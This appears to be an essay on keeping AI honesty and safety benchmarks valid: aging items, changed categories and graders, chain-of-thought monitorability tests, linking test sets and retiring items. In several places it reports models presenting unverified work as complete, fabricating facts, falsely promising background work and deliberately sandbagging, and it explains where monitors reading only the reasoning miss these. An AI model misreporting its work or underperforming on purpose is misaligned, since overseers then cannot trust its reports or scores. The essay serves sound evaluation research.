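The correct answer to a factual question can change after a developer writes the test. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used factuality tests and found that a considerable portion of their items were outdated. A newer model can lose points on these items for giving the current answer. Items about dishonesty are less vulnerable to this problem. If an assistant says it searched for a ferry time but never ran the search, it has lied even if the timetable has since changed, and the tool record will show that no search took place.

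A developer can also change its own rules. OpenAI used to train its models on a single policy for when to ask users to confirm an action on their computer. It trained GPT-5.4 instead to follow a policy given in its instructions, and other companies can set part of that policy for their own products. OpenAI wrote a new version of the confirmation test and ran earlier models on it. Rerunning them keeps the comparison fair, because their older scores measured compliance with a rule that no longer applied.

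A new category definition is more confusing when only some of the models seem to have been tested under it. In July 2026 OpenAI merged the harassment category of its Production Benchmarks into the hate category and renamed the violence category gore. The table shows the scores in the April and July system cards, where higher is better.

| Category | GPT-5.4, April | GPT-5.4, July | GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.5, July |
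|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.868 | 1.000 |
| Harassment | 0.790 | merged | 0.822 | merged |
| Violence, later gore | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.800 |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.917 |

GPT-5.5's scores changed in almost every category, while those of GPT-5.4 and two older models stayed the same to three decimal places in all of them, including hate, which now supposedly covered harassment too. OpenAI probably carried the older scores over from April. If so, GPT-5.5's higher hate score (1.000, against 0.943 for GPT-5.4) comes from a different test.

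Merging the categories can't by itself explain GPT-5.5's perfect score, because combining the April items would give a result between 0.822 and 0.868. OpenAI may have corrected the translation items that had wrongly lowered the April hate score, or it may have tested a newer version of the model.

OpenAI has also changed what it measures on user-flagged conversations. In April it counted false claims and responses containing an error. In July it counted responses containing any error and responses that repeated the specific error the user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. The second July measure is useful for checking whether a known mistake has gone. But if some of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.5, it also favours GPT-5.6 Sol, which can avoid repeating those errors while making just as many others.

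New categories can change an overall score too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added emotional reliance and mental health to the Production Benchmarks and warned that these tests "may evolve over time". OpenAI builds such tests to be hard, so adding a category could lower the average across all categories even if the model stays the same. Reporting a separate score for each category avoids this problem.

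### Changes in the grader

After changing a grader, a developer can recompute an old model's scores only if it still has the model or the model's saved answers. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5 on the Challenging Prompts.

Recomputing scores can also change how two models compare. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of answers in 5,000 realistic health conversations. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 63.3% for GPT-5.2 and 62.6% for GPT-5.4. In April it published recomputed scores from an updated version of the test. Before adjustment for length, GPT-5.2 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 55.7%, so the gap had grown from less than one point to five. GPT-5.4's average answer had also become about a third shorter, so the change probably involved more than grading.

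A grader can also go wrong because the models change but the grader doesn't. OpenAI has tests for monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from the model's chain of thought. GPT-5.4 appeared to do much worse than GPT-5 on two of these tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory. When OpenAI's staff read the individual cases, they found that much of the decline might come from the grading.

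The Memory test gives a model a hint and checks whether the monitor detects that the model used it. In many cases, GPT-5.4's chain of thought mentioned the hint and appeared to use it, and the monitor flagged this. The grader that read the final answer found no effect of the hint, so the test counted the flag as a false alarm. In Anti-Scheming, the monitor checked for suspicious behaviour in general, while the answer grader checked for one kind of misconduct. Their results differed, for instance, when a model attempted something wrong and then admitted it.

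OpenAI published the bad results, then dropped both tests until it could repair them. Its explanation is plausible, but these were the tests on which its newest model's scores had fallen most. A developer that investigates only bad results will miss the grading errors that make its models look good.

Changes in how models reason are a bigger problem for honesty tests because many labels depend on the chain of thought. In tests with broken tools, GPT-5.5 often stated in its reasoning that it would answer as though its changes had worked. GPT-5.6 Sol more often treated the fault as temporary or planned to disclose it, then presented unverified work as complete in the final answer. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed more of these cases. OpenAI reports that monitorability fell again with GPT-6 Astra.

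OpenAI's honesty graders see the final answer as well as the reasoning, so they should catch many false reports of completed work. They are most likely to miss fabricated facts, because they need some indication in the reasoning that a fact was knowingly made up. If a new model's reasoning no longer includes expressions of doubt, an unchanged grader will flag fewer fabrications even if users receive just as many.

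### Keeping the trend or keeping up with use

If a developer freezes the set, every model gets the same items, so a change in the score is easier to attribute to the model. But the items gradually stop resembling current use. Refreshing the set keeps it close to current use, though a change in the score may then come from the new items.

If the old set still works, the developer can run new models on both sets. If it no longer works, perhaps because a tool can't be simulated or too many items have leaked into training, the developer can link the two sets through a model that has been tested on both.

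Suppose a model fails 15% of the items in set A and 30% of those in its replacement, set B. The next model takes only set B and fails 24%. It fails 24/30, or 80%, as often as its predecessor, so its linked failure rate on set A is

15% × (24 / 30) = 12%.

This assumes that the ratio between the two models' failure rates is the same on both sets, which can be false even in a simple case. Suppose both sets contain only invented searches and concealed uncertainty. The first model fails 40% of the search items and 10% of the uncertainty items. Search items make up one sixth of set A and two thirds of set B, which gives the 15% and 30% above. The next model could reach 24% on set B in different ways.

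| Next model's failure rate on searches | On uncertainty | On set B | True rate on set A | Linked rate on set A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 10% | 24% | 13.5% | 12% |
| 28% | 16% | 24% | 18% | 12% |

In the second row, the new model is worse than its predecessor at admitting uncertainty and would do worse on set A, yet the link shows an improvement. Linking each type of failure separately would avoid this particular error.

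HealthBench shows how inaccurate it can be to link scores between two real tests. OpenAI reports scores on both the original and a version for clinicians, HealthBench Professional. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the length-adjusted score on the clinicians' version rose from 51.8 to 60.5. If the score on the original had risen by the same ratio, it would have gone from 56.5 to 66.0, but it only reached 57.0. OpenAI believes the original, now over a year old, is close to the point where noise hides any further progress.

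If set B consists of the first model's own recent failures, that selection makes the model look worse than it is, and the link exaggerates the next model's improvement. The error compounds if this happens at every refresh. If each link made an unchanged failure rate appear to fall by 20%, five links would make it appear to fall by about two thirds.

Linking also adds noise. With 500 items in each set and independent results, the linked estimate of 12% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 16%, which includes the first model's 15%.

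### A scheme for upkeep

The following scheme combines a frozen set with a refreshed one. The sizes are illustrative, and a developer with few confirmed failures would need smaller sets.

| Part | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Frozen core | Keeps 500 items with the same prefixes, tool simulation and settings, and runs them on every candidate |
| Rolling part | Keeps another 500 items from recent failures and replaces a third of them every six months |
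| Overlap | Runs both the current model and the candidate on outgoing and incoming items before each replacement |
| Human regrading | Has people label a random sample of passes and failures from both models at each release |
| Retirement | Removes items or whole categories under rules written before the candidate's results are known |

The developer reports the core and the rolling part separately. If a candidate improves on the core but not on the rolling part, the core may be outdated, or the model may have memorised the core's items during training. Fresh failures can help distinguish these explanations. The developer should save every answer for later regrading.

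Human regrading has to include answers that the grader passed. Suppose the grader fails 20% of the old model's answers and 15% of the candidate's, and people agree with 95% of those failures for both models. They also find dishonesty in 2% of the old model's passing answers and 7% of the candidate's. The corrected failure rates are then

old model: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 20.6%

candidate: 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.07 = 20.2%.

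Almost all of the improvement has disappeared. If the developer had checked only the answers marked as failures, the grader would have looked equally good for both models. Checking about 200 passing answers from each model would be just enough to detect a difference of this size in the missed cases.

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a useful precedent for retiring tests. One of their tests concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. They sample each problem 30 times with a prompt change that should induce sandbagging and 30 times without it, then measure the monitor only on problems where the change had an effect. Late in one training run, the change had almost stopped affecting the model. Some problems still appeared affected by chance, and monitorability seemed to fall because the monitor had nothing to detect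 in them.

Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to choose the problems and the other 40% to score the monitor. They don't report a result if fewer than 10% of the problems qualify. The sandbagging test was below this limit from about step 600 of that training run onward. For tests without such a change to the prompt, they require at least three positive cases.

A failure-derived set needs a similar minimum for any measure that depends on the remaining failures, such as how well the grader detects them. GPT-5.6 Sol made so few false promises of background work that each of its monitorability results for that behaviour rested on two to five cases. OpenAI calls the apparent decline in monitorability highly uncertain. The low failure rate is still meaningful, and the developer should keep reporting it.

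The developer can retire an individual item when its tools no longer exist and can't be simulated, when a policy change makes the old label wrong, or when human reviewers repeatedly disagree about it. A candidate model's failure on an item should never be a reason to retire it. When the developer does remove items, it should rescore the earlier models without them and publish both sets of results. Items that every recent model passes can move to a reserve that the developer runs less often but with more replays, since a later model may start failing them again.
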